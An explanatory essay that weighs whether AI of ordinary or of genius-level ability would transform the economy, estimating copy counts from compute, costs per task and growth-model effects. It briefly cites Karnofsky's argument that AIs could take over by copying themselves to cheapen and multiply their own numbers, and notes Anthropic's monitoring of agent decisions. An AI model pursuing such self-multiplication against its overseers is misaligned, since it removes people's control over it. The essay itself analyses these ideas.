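# Would AI need to be smarter than Einstein to transform the economy, or would average human ability be enough?

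## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change an economy by taking over work that people now do, by doing far more of that work than people have time for, or by doing things that no person can do. Forecasters, economists and AI researchers disagree about which of these would matter most. A common view is that radical change would require a machine that thinks far better than any human, with Albert Einstein as the usual example of the human limit. The opposing view is that ordinary human ability would be enough, because a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, at high speed and in every occupation at once.

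People who write about AI have long imagined a single mind far smarter than any human. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Bostrom wrote later that in the longer run, "biological human brains might cease to be the predominant nexus of Earthly intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, describes the machine he dreamed of when young in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. His example is Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels, which started from "I think therefore I am" and deduced the existence of "rice pudding and income tax" before anyone connected its data banks. Yudkowsky grants that this is reasoning from fiction. Still, such a mind would hardly need colleagues or experiments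 to transform an economy.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the rival claim in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said the whole case for concern holds even "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human", because people can copy an AI, set the copies to work on making AI cheaper to run, and then afford more copies. He was arguing about danger, but he had already applied the same mechanism to economic growth. In *The Duplicator*, he imagines a device that clones people instantly and argues that it would make the world economy grow explosively. In a companion essay on his blog Cold Takes, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he writes that an economy that has doubled every few decades could double every year or every month until it ran into physical limits.

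### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a machine could outdo a person. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it has more minds or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

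Making a worker faster has a different effect from adding more workers. A person working ten times as fast would look up a fact online in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. Adding workers helps when a job can be split into parts done at the same time, but the workers must then spend some of their effort keeping each other informed. The guide concludes that a fast system could do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything. The possible exception is work that benefits from a group's varied knowledge and ways of thinking, though a single fast system might try different approaches in turn.

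Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He treats all three forms as equal in their indirect abilities, since a large enough crowd of ordinary minds could eventually design a better mind. His claim does not include how long this would take, which is most of what matters for an economy.

Part of the public disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Bostrom's use of the term includes machines whose individual thoughts would be unremarkable. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines that form as a system that does "what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the quality form as a mind that is "qualitatively much more intelligent". So two people can agree that a billion fast machines of ordinary intelligence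 would transform the economy and still disagree about whether that counts as superintelligence. It is clearer to use "superhuman intelligence" only for thinking of a quality that no human reaches, and to describe everything else as human-quality thinking done faster or by more copies. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task.

### Average at what

"Average human ability" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity causes more trouble. It can mean the ability of a typical person, or that of a typical worker in each occupation, so that the machine nurses as well as an ordinary nurse and audits as well as an ordinary auditor. People who say "no smarter than a human" sometimes mean a higher standard, the ability of the best human expert in every field.

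If "average human ability" means what the typical adult can do, an AI with that ability at every task could not do most skilled jobs. It could not remove an appendix, wire a building, fly an airliner or draft a merger agreement, because almost no one can do such work without training. Running many copies of the AI would not help, since even ten thousand untrained adults working together could not operate on a patient successfully.

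There is a more generous way to take the typical person, as someone with ordinary capacity to learn. A machine like that could go through surgical training once, and every later copy would start out trained. This closes much of the gap to the typical surgeon, though probably not all of it, because medical schools do not choose their students at random. (Surgery also needs hands, or robots that can replace them, and it makes a large difference to any forecast whether it covers physical jobs or only work done at a computer.)

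In economics, human-level AI means AI that can do every job about as well as the typical worker in it, at no greater cost. Its work in any one occupation would be ordinary, but no human has ever had its range. Growth models usually treat a task as automated once a machine can do it about as well as the people who now do it, at no greater cost. They then calculate how output changes as the share of automated tasks rises.

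People who claim that average human ability would be enough do not always argue from average ability. In an earlier post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed AIs with "similar capabilities to humans", but in the 2023 interview he described copies "as capable as the most capable humans". Tom Davidson, who studied the economics of AI at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI would soon supply the equivalent of billions of top human researchers, and that companies could copy the very best of them. These are arguments that large numbers of the best experts would be enough, and they may well be right. But they do not show that large numbers of typical workers would be enough, because that depends on how much of progress comes from exceptional people.

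Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a still higher bar in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use everything a remote worker can, from a keyboard to video calls, and work on a task alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that he compared such AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, possibly one to two years away.

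This machine is slightly more capable than the best human expert and far less capable than Deep Thought. It is also fast, and there are many copies of it. Powerful AI is therefore a poor test of how smart AI would need to be, because a forecast that starts from it combines better thinking, faster thinking and more thinkers, and a reader cannot tell which of them produces the result.

### From the mouse to Einstein

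How much the choice of standard matters depends partly on how long AI would take to get from average ability to genius, and so on how far apart the two are. Yudkowsky thinks the distance is tiny. He says people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with minds in that range in everyday life. He instead puts the mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a longer line, with the last two almost touching. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum and differ only by "engine tweaks", whereas the chimpanzee has a different design. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein ought to be "way off on the right".

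Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains what the diagram would imply for forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander had found this convincing, but he began to question it after reading longer records compiled by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to progress from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go had seemed to support the idea, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion within months, but they had improved gradually before that leap.

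Alexander tries several ways of reconciling the two. Grace suggests that harmful mutations spread people out along the scale. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that shows little about how hard it would be to build a better one. Alexander thinks this doesn't solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems vastly greater than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. He also considers that brains may have evolved for other things and play chess only by clumsy improvisation, so that bad players use hardly any of their real capacity. But driving relies on skills that brains did evolve for, and when he wrote, self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. His third explanation is that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so average out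 somewhere in the human range. He finds it surprising that the average would land there so often.

Alexander says the explanation that fits all the data is that the range of human intelligence really is enormous, though he finds this explanation the hardest to believe. He offers brain volume as a very weak proxy for intelligence. In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees, so the gap between the largest and smallest human brains was about as large as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. If the range is that wide, steady AI progress would take a long time to cross it. Alexander also infers that if evolution stretched intelligence so far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

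Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Yudkowsky counts differences in brain design and Grace counts years of engineering, while an employer would count work done. A small change in design could take decades to engineer, or could separate a competent physicist from one who founds a new field. Chess is also a narrow test, and most of those programs were built by hand for that one game, so their progress may not predict that of general-purpose models. Neither side's evidence shows how quickly AI would pass through the human range at ordinary jobs.

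Davidson expects AI to advance quickly. In an extract on Good Ventures' page *80,000 Hours podcast*, he imagines giving AI systems a brain ten times bigger, which he likens to repeating the jump from chimpanzee to human. He suggests this could take them from 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to all of them in about a year, though he says this is intuition. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Second Thoughts instead expects AI to spend years, if not decades, only modestly ahead of people, because AI would master some kinds of work much later than others and because scarce computing hardware slows AI research itself.

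If Davidson is right, AI would surpass typical-worker ability before most firms had reorganised around it, and any boom that followed would come in good part from better machines as well as from having many of them. If progress were slower, AI would stay within the human range for years, and whether that was enough to transform the economy would be a practical question for anyone planning a career or a budget.

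### How much change counts

"Transform the economy" needs a threshold too. Karnofsky's is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. He told the 80,000 Hours audience that the technological changes of the past fifty years, from the crude computers of 1970 to the modern laptop, would then fit into five. The economist Benjamin Jones also uses a factor of ten but applies it to the rate of progress, which may not change in proportion to output.

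These standards are more similar than they look. Davidson roughly estimates that major changes came every few hundred to a thousand years in farming societies and come about every fifty years in industrial ones. By that estimate, the industrial revolution sped up change very roughly six to twenty times. That speed-up was spread over generations, while Davidson's explosive growth could arrive within a few years of the machines. Karnofsky's cloning device, with output doubling yearly or monthly, would exceed all these standards.

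Growth could rise well above its ordinary rate without reaching any of these thresholds. Growth of 7% a year would double world output in a decade, which has never happened, but it would still be far below 30%. So someone can consistently believe that AI with the ability of a typical worker would make the world much richer but would not transform the economy in Davidson's sense.

### Bottlenecks and the returns to intelligence

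Much of the argument about ordinary and exceptional ability depends on two ideas from economics. One is the bottleneck, a task or input that limits the whole result however much the others improve. Amodei's example is an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. Second Thoughts gives the examples of an assembly-line worker who cannot go faster than the line and a support agent who can talk only as fast as the customer.

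The returns to intelligence are how much more gets done when better thinking is applied to a problem and everything else stays the same. They vary from problem to problem. Amodei notes that particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so even a far better theorist might not get much further, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner. He expects such limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as intelligence is used to get around them. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior minds would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

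Second Thoughts retells an old puzzle that shows the benefit of better thinking when nothing else limits progress. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, and a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to work out the first leg, 12 miles, notice that each later leg is a fifth as long as the one before, and add up the infinite series. It is much quicker to see that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. On a large project, such differences multiply. A plan with twice as many steps takes four times as long if the person carrying it out also takes twice as long over each step.

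According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann was given a puzzle that can be solved either by summing an infinite series or by spotting a trick. He answered at once, and when the questioner assumed he knew the trick, he said he had summed the series. He was fast enough not to need the insight. A large, fast AI workforce of ordinary ability could also do without insight on problems that have a long route to the answer, provided it can follow each step. If it can't do one of the steps at all, running more copies at higher speed won't get it past that step.

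## How one trained model becomes a large and fast workforce

Training a large AI model occupies an enormous number of computers for months. When training ends, the company can use the same computers to run a great many copies of the model at once, because each copy needs only a tiny fraction of them. Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that the number of AI workers depends on the hardware, since software costs nothing to copy. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies, and the copies can do different jobs.

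### Where the copies come from

AI models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. Engineers measure compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model performs about two operations per active parameter to produce one token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for that token. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training takes more operations because, after each prediction, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

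So it costs only about three times as much to learn from a token as to produce one. Training takes far more compute than running because a model trains on trillions of tokens, while a copy at work produces perhaps a few dozen each second. This formula turns the difference into a number of copies:

copies = (training compute ÷ training time) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

The first bracket is the number of operations the training computers perform each second, and the second is the number that one copy needs.

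Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model over 100 days. Its computers then perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If we assume the model has 200 billion active parameters, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations, so the same computers can produce about 145 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 14 million copies of the model if each produces 10 tokens a second, or 1.4 million if each produces 100.

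Ten tokens a second is a little faster than a person thinks. Epoch AI estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that people think at about 380 words a minute, which is about eight tokens a second, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day.

By the six-operation rule, the model in the example trained on about 420 trillion tokens. A single copy producing 10 tokens a second would need 1.3 million years to produce that many, but the company's computers processed them in 100 days. The number of copies those computers can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with twice as many parameters needs twice as many computers to train on the same text in the same time, but each copy also takes twice as much compute to run.

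AI companies also own or rent many more computers than they use for a final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments. If it had used all its compute to run copies of one model, it could have run far more than the formula gives. Its total compute also grew more than fourfold in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is far faster than any country can increase its human workforce.

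### Memory, long contexts and hidden reasoning

Computers run models less efficiently than they train them, but the figure of 14 million copies is based on equal efficiency. Dean assumes that chips achieve about 40% of their theoretical speed in training, while Epoch AI expects only 5% to 30% when they run models. At those lower rates, the 14 million copies would fall to between about 1.8 million and 11 million.

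Much of the loss comes from memory. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored information about the text so far, called the context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Fetching the parameters takes a little under a thousandth of a second, and one fetch serves every copy running on the rack, which makes it efficient to run hundreds of copies together. But the rack has to fetch each copy's context separately for every token.

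An agent working through a large program or a long legal file therefore takes up much more of the hardware than a chatbot answering a short question. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce with this model. Its estimates were 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 tokens (a typical length for coding agents), and 500 million for 128,000 tokens. If every copy ran at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept, those chips could support at most about 570 million copies at the shortest length and 14 million at the longest.

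A copy is also not equivalent to one worker, because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is often hidden from the user, but its tokens use compute like any others. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. The tasks came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens' worth in an hour.

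The computers in the example could therefore do between 520,000 and 5.2 million hours of human work every hour. Because they can run all 168 hours of the week, they could match the output of about 2 million to 22 million people working 40-hour weeks. This estimate makes no allowance for inefficient hardware and covers only tasks that the model can do.

### Why speed and number are not interchangeable

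In the formula, making each copy ten times faster leaves a tenth as many copies, so total output stays the same. On real hardware, making copies faster reduces total output. Dean calculated the tradeoff for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips that he expected a leading company to have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but produces about 93% fewer tokens in total. To reach that speed, the company has to spread each running model over several chips and let only a few copies share each fetch of the parameters.

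A company might still accept this tradeoff, because many jobs contain steps that must be done in order. A programmer tracking down a fault, for example, needs the result of one test to know what to test next. Nine copies would finish this work no sooner than one, since eight would be waiting for the ninth, but one copy working nine times as fast could finish it in a ninth of the time.

Most projects combine steps that must be done in order with work that people can divide. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, with 20 spent on the ordered steps and 80 on the divisible work. With n workers it takes 20 + 80/n days, so nine workers finish in about 29 days and a million workers still need 20. A single worker who is ten times as fast finishes in 10. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes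 a case at Anthropic, where AI now writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become the new bottleneck.

Speed only helps if a copy can complete the whole chain of steps. A copy that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't notice its own mistakes, would complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. AI systems have improved greatly at long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could handle tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length when it succeeds half the time.

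Estimates of how much serial speed helps differ even in AI research, where companies have the most experience with it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a gain of that size, about fortyfold if it means faster serial work, would much more than double the pace. The post's guess is that about a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double it. Neither figure comes from an experiment, but both imply that progress speeds up less than the work does, partly because researchers must wait for results.

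### What copies gain and lose by being alike

Copies of a trained model have some advantages over people. A person needs about 20 years of education to reach a doctorate, as Shulman points out, but a new copy starts work fully trained. It doesn't sleep or lose interest. A company can start a thousand copies for an afternoon's work and shut them down in the evening, which no employer could do with staff. Better software also takes effect immediately on every chip the company already has, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards.

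Learning could spread in the same way. If one accountant works out how to handle an awkward tax rule, each colleague still has to learn it, but a company could train the lesson into a model once and every copy would have it. Epoch AI thinks millions of copies could acquire missing skills very quickly by learning on the job and pooling what they learn. But someone has to collect the lessons and retrain the model, or the copies have to leave notes for one another, and reading the notes lengthens their contexts.

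Coordinating copies would take effort, as coordinating people does. Ten workers who all need to keep in touch form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Human organisations use managers and divide work so that most people need to talk to only a few others, and copies could do the same. Copies can read a colleague's report in seconds, and they should have less to explain because they share background knowledge. But somebody still has to divide the work sensibly, and two copies that change the same software at once can undo each other's work, just as two programmers can.

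Using many copies can also partly make up for weak ability. Shulman expects companies to run less capable AIs thousands of times to match one human worker, for example by generating many answers and taking a majority vote. If nine workers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single worker.

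Identical copies are likely to share many of their mistakes, because they learned the same things from the same text. Statisticians measure this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the estimates of n workers whose errors have a correlation of r is only as accurate as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million copies is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones.

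Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave a similar number when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a few companies might each run a million copies of a few top AIs. He said this would mean "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He was worried about who would hold power, but the same lack of variety would be a problem for a research institute that wanted many approaches to a question.

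The similarity between copies would matter less for much ordinary work. A firm that processes insurance claims, for example, wants consistent decisions. One misunderstanding could affect every claim before anyone noticed, but a single correction would then fix all the copies. In Amodei's account, a company might train separate groups of copies for particular tasks. That would add some variety, but groups trained from the same model would probably keep many of its blind spots.

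### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

Published estimates of the AI workforce range from millions to hundreds of millions, and they often count different things. At the speeds Amodei gives for powerful AI, even one million copies would do as much in a day as 10 to 100 million people, if the work could be divided among them. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted hundreds of millions of human-level AIs working on AI research.

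Shulman also arrives at the equivalent of hundreds of millions of workers. Chip factories were producing tens of millions of advanced processors a year, he said, and each might do the work of 40 or more existing workers. The longer working week accounts for about a factor of four, and much of the rest comes from assuming that each processor has the ability of the very best people in the field. For AI of ordinary ability, the number would be lower. Milkweed's *Compute as People*, a personal newsletter, estimates that half an hour on an H100 chip replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. One chip running all week would then equal about eight full-time workers.

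Epoch AI estimated the size of this workforce for OpenAI alone in 2025, when it put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the tokens in a day of human thought gives 80 million workers, and dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which compares computers with the estimated computing power of a human brain, would give only about 100,000.

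*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a similar estimate of 6.8 million AI workers. But this estimate is for the whole world and assumes a particular number of tokens per worker, so its agreement with Epoch AI's figure is probably a coincidence.

An AI workforce of seven million would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but at most about a hundredth of the world's workforce. Epoch AI concludes that this would be too few to cause explosive growth, even if each AI could fully replace a person. But it would be very large for AI research, since Epoch AI counted about 10,000 employees of all kinds at the leading companies. *Counting AGIs* makes the same comparison and puts the number of human researchers behind recent progress at thousands to tens of thousands. Karnofsky's loop, in which copies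 make AI cheaper and so pay for more copies, could start from a workforce of seven million.

Measured speeds fit the speed half of Amodei's claim, but how well depends on which human activity they are compared with. He based that part on models reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. In spot checks that Epoch AI reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 produced about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50 to 60. At these speeds, a model can write a page in roughly 10 to 20 seconds, far faster than anyone types. That is only about four to seven times as fast as human thinking at eight tokens a second.

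Since the models do much of their thinking by writing tokens, the second comparison is fairer for difficult work. At 45 tokens a second, a copy that needed 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour would finish it in 37 minutes. If it needed a million, it would take more than six hours. Newer models may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 did, and models read existing text much faster than they write. Still, on hard tasks, the advantage of AI in 2026 seems to come more from running many copies than from the speed of each copy.

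Anthropic has published the clearest picture of such a workforce in use, with figures on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. This is three times Epoch AI's estimate, from a year earlier, of the combined staff of all the leading AI companies. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions and sent only about 50 cases a week to people for review.

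Thirty thousand is also far below what the hardware would allow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. At Milkweed's rate, those chips could do 2.4 million hours of expert work every hour. Most of them were presumably serving customers, training models or running experiments, and an agent may spend much of its time waiting for other software. So 30,000 is the number Anthropic found worth running for its own work, alongside its other uses of the chips.

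Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each of these agents contributes, so it would be a mistake to count them as 30,000 extra employees. METR had unusual access when it examined the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What an hour of AI work costs

An AI workforce would spread quickly through an economy only if it were cheaper than people. Epoch AI gives the example of a bug that takes a software engineer an hour to fix, at a cost of $50 to $100 in wages. GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for the same fix, using 100,000 to a million tokens at $10 per million. The same number of tokens would cost $3 to $30 with GPT-5.5, which was priced at about $30 per million in May 2026. Kimi K2.6, priced at $4 per million, would cost 40 cents to $4 if it could fix the bug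 with the same number of tokens.

Those prices are for successful attempts. Suppose a model costs $10 an attempt and succeeds half the time, and an engineer paid $75 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result. A correct repair then costs $45 on average, and more than half of that is the engineer's time. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that at OpenAI more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. He also calculates that a fortyfold increase in compute spending there produced only three times as many hours of work.

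Research can cost more than routine programming. The news site gentic.news describes an AI safety project in which Anthropic's agents worked for 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project was trying to close, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents did better by putting in ten times as many hours. The agents may also have cost more in total, since the two people would have cost $8,000 at $100 an hour.

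These prices could rise. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold. Some Apple engineers reportedly have a token allowance of $300 a day, or nearly $40 an hour over an eight-hour day. If chips remain scarce, companies will bid up the price of the largest models until only the most valuable work justifies it.

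But smaller models are catching up with earlier large ones, and Epoch AI expects them to take over everyday uses. Work that needs only ordinary ability would be the easiest to move to smaller models, so it could keep getting cheaper even while the price of the best AI rose.

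## How more workers of ordinary ability would raise growth

If AI can do work for less than people can, companies have a reason to buy more AI labor. A growing AI workforce could speed up economic growth by producing more goods and services with existing technology and by doing more research to improve that technology. A growing human workforce already does both, but slowly, because the world's population grows by only about 1% a year.

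### Workers that investment can buy

Economists often write output as a function of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers, K is the value of capital and A is the level of technology. The powers 0.7 and 0.3 set how strongly output responds to each input. They add up to 1, so doubling both workers and capital doubles output, much as a second factory with a second workforce would.

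Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 23%. An office worker, for example, gains much more from a first computer than from a third. An economy that saves a fixed share of its income therefore gets less growth from each year's saving, until all the saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment. After that, output can grow only through a larger workforce or better technology.

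This limit disappears if a firm can buy an AI worker as it buys a machine. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how fast such an economy would grow with technology held fixed. They assumed that the economy saves 20% of its output and that an AI worker costs $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware to match a rough estimate of the human brain's processing power. In their model, the best split of investment is 70% for AI workers and 30% for other capital, which gives each AI worker about $6,400 of other capital.

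With technology at the American level of 2019, this $21,400 package produces about $32,400 of output a year. The economy saves a fifth of that, nearly $6,500, which buys 30% of another package. The number of AI workers, the stock of equipment and total output therefore all grow by 30% a year, without a single new invention. For a saving rate s and a price of c dollars per AI worker, the formula is:

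growth rate = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Growth could be even faster at the start, when there is plenty of equipment for new workers to use. A fifth of American output in 2019, about $4 trillion, would have paid for 267 million AI workers at $15,000 each. The country had about 180 million human workers that year. Chipmakers could not produce enough chips for that many AI workers in a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores how such demand would affect the price.

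The result depends heavily on that price. By their figures, an H100 chip costs $30,000 and could run about 1.6 brain-sized workers, so each worker would cost about $19,000 before electricity, and growth would be about 26%. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. The price of computing hardware was halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the higher price would take about eight years to fall to $15,000. If wear cut the value of chips and equipment by 30% each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow at 30%.

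A less obvious assumption is that AI workers could work with very little equipment. The $6,400 per worker is about a sixtieth of what the average American worker had in 2019. That might be enough for auditing accounts, but hardly for building houses. Nobody has observed an economy with anything like this mix of workers and equipment.

Growth would also depend on demand for the extra output. When a country's population doubles, its total output may double without the average person getting richer. AI workers would not consume what they made, so existing people would have to want far more of the same goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth harder, but reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

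### More researchers and more ideas

Two people can't use the same desk at once, but any number of people can use the same formula. A discovery can therefore raise the productivity of every worker in the economy, including the researchers who make the next discovery. Economists describe this process with an idea production function, which relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries:

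growth rate of A = θ × S^λ ÷ A^φ

S is research effort, and θ is a constant that fits the formula to the units used. The power λ (lambda) sets the penalty for parallel effort. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The power φ (phi) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

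Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that the effective number of researchers had risen about twentyfold since 1930, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Some of that rise could reflect the penalty for parallel effort rather than ideas getting harder to find, and the two are hard to measure separately. Assuming λ is 0.75, they estimated φ at 2.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same two values. At those values, doubling the number of researchers makes technology advance 1.68 times as fast at first. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the original pace takes about nine times as many researchers as at the start.

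A single increase in research effort therefore raises growth only temporarily. With ten times as many researchers, technology would at first improve 5.6 times as fast. The pace would then drop back as ideas became harder to find, leaving technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Lasting growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year (4% × 0.75 ÷ 2.4).

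AI workers would connect this formula to the first one, because a larger economy could buy more researchers. Suppose output rises by 1% and the economy invests the gain in the same proportions as before. Research effort rises by 1%, which eventually improves technology by λ ÷ φ, or about 0.32%. Everything else that investment can build also rises by 1%, which raises output by d%, where d is 1 if investment can build every input that matters. Growth accelerates if

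λ ÷ φ + d > 1

because each round of investment then pays for a proportionally larger one. If the sum is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a rate set by whatever investment cannot build.

At present, investment can build capital but not workers, so d is about 0.3 and the sum is at most 0.62. With AI workers, d could be as high as 1 and the sum as high as 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth would accelerate with d as low as 0.68, so it could accelerate even if land and other scarce resources limited output considerably.

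Growth would accelerate gradually. With d at 1 and Bloom's values, the growth rate eventually rises by about a sixth each time output doubles, so an economy growing at 30% a year would reach 35% after one doubling and 41% after two. In the model, each doubling would come sooner than the last, until output became infinite on a particular date, which economists call a singularity. A real economy would run short of something it needs before that date.

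Erdil and Besiroglu think history supports this theory fairly well. Growth sped up over the centuries when better technology fed more people, who produced more ideas. It stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children. But the data for distant centuries are poor, and some economists think institutions explain more of the record.

### How fast research effort could grow

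MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. They calculate the AI figure from two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing capacity available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

The paper describes this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because a 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, compared with about 4% for people. The gap is smaller when measured in doubling times, which are under three months for AI and about 18 years for people. The calculation assumes that all technical progress goes into running more copies of AI at the same level of ability, so it shows the effect that more copies alone could have, and better models would add to that effect.

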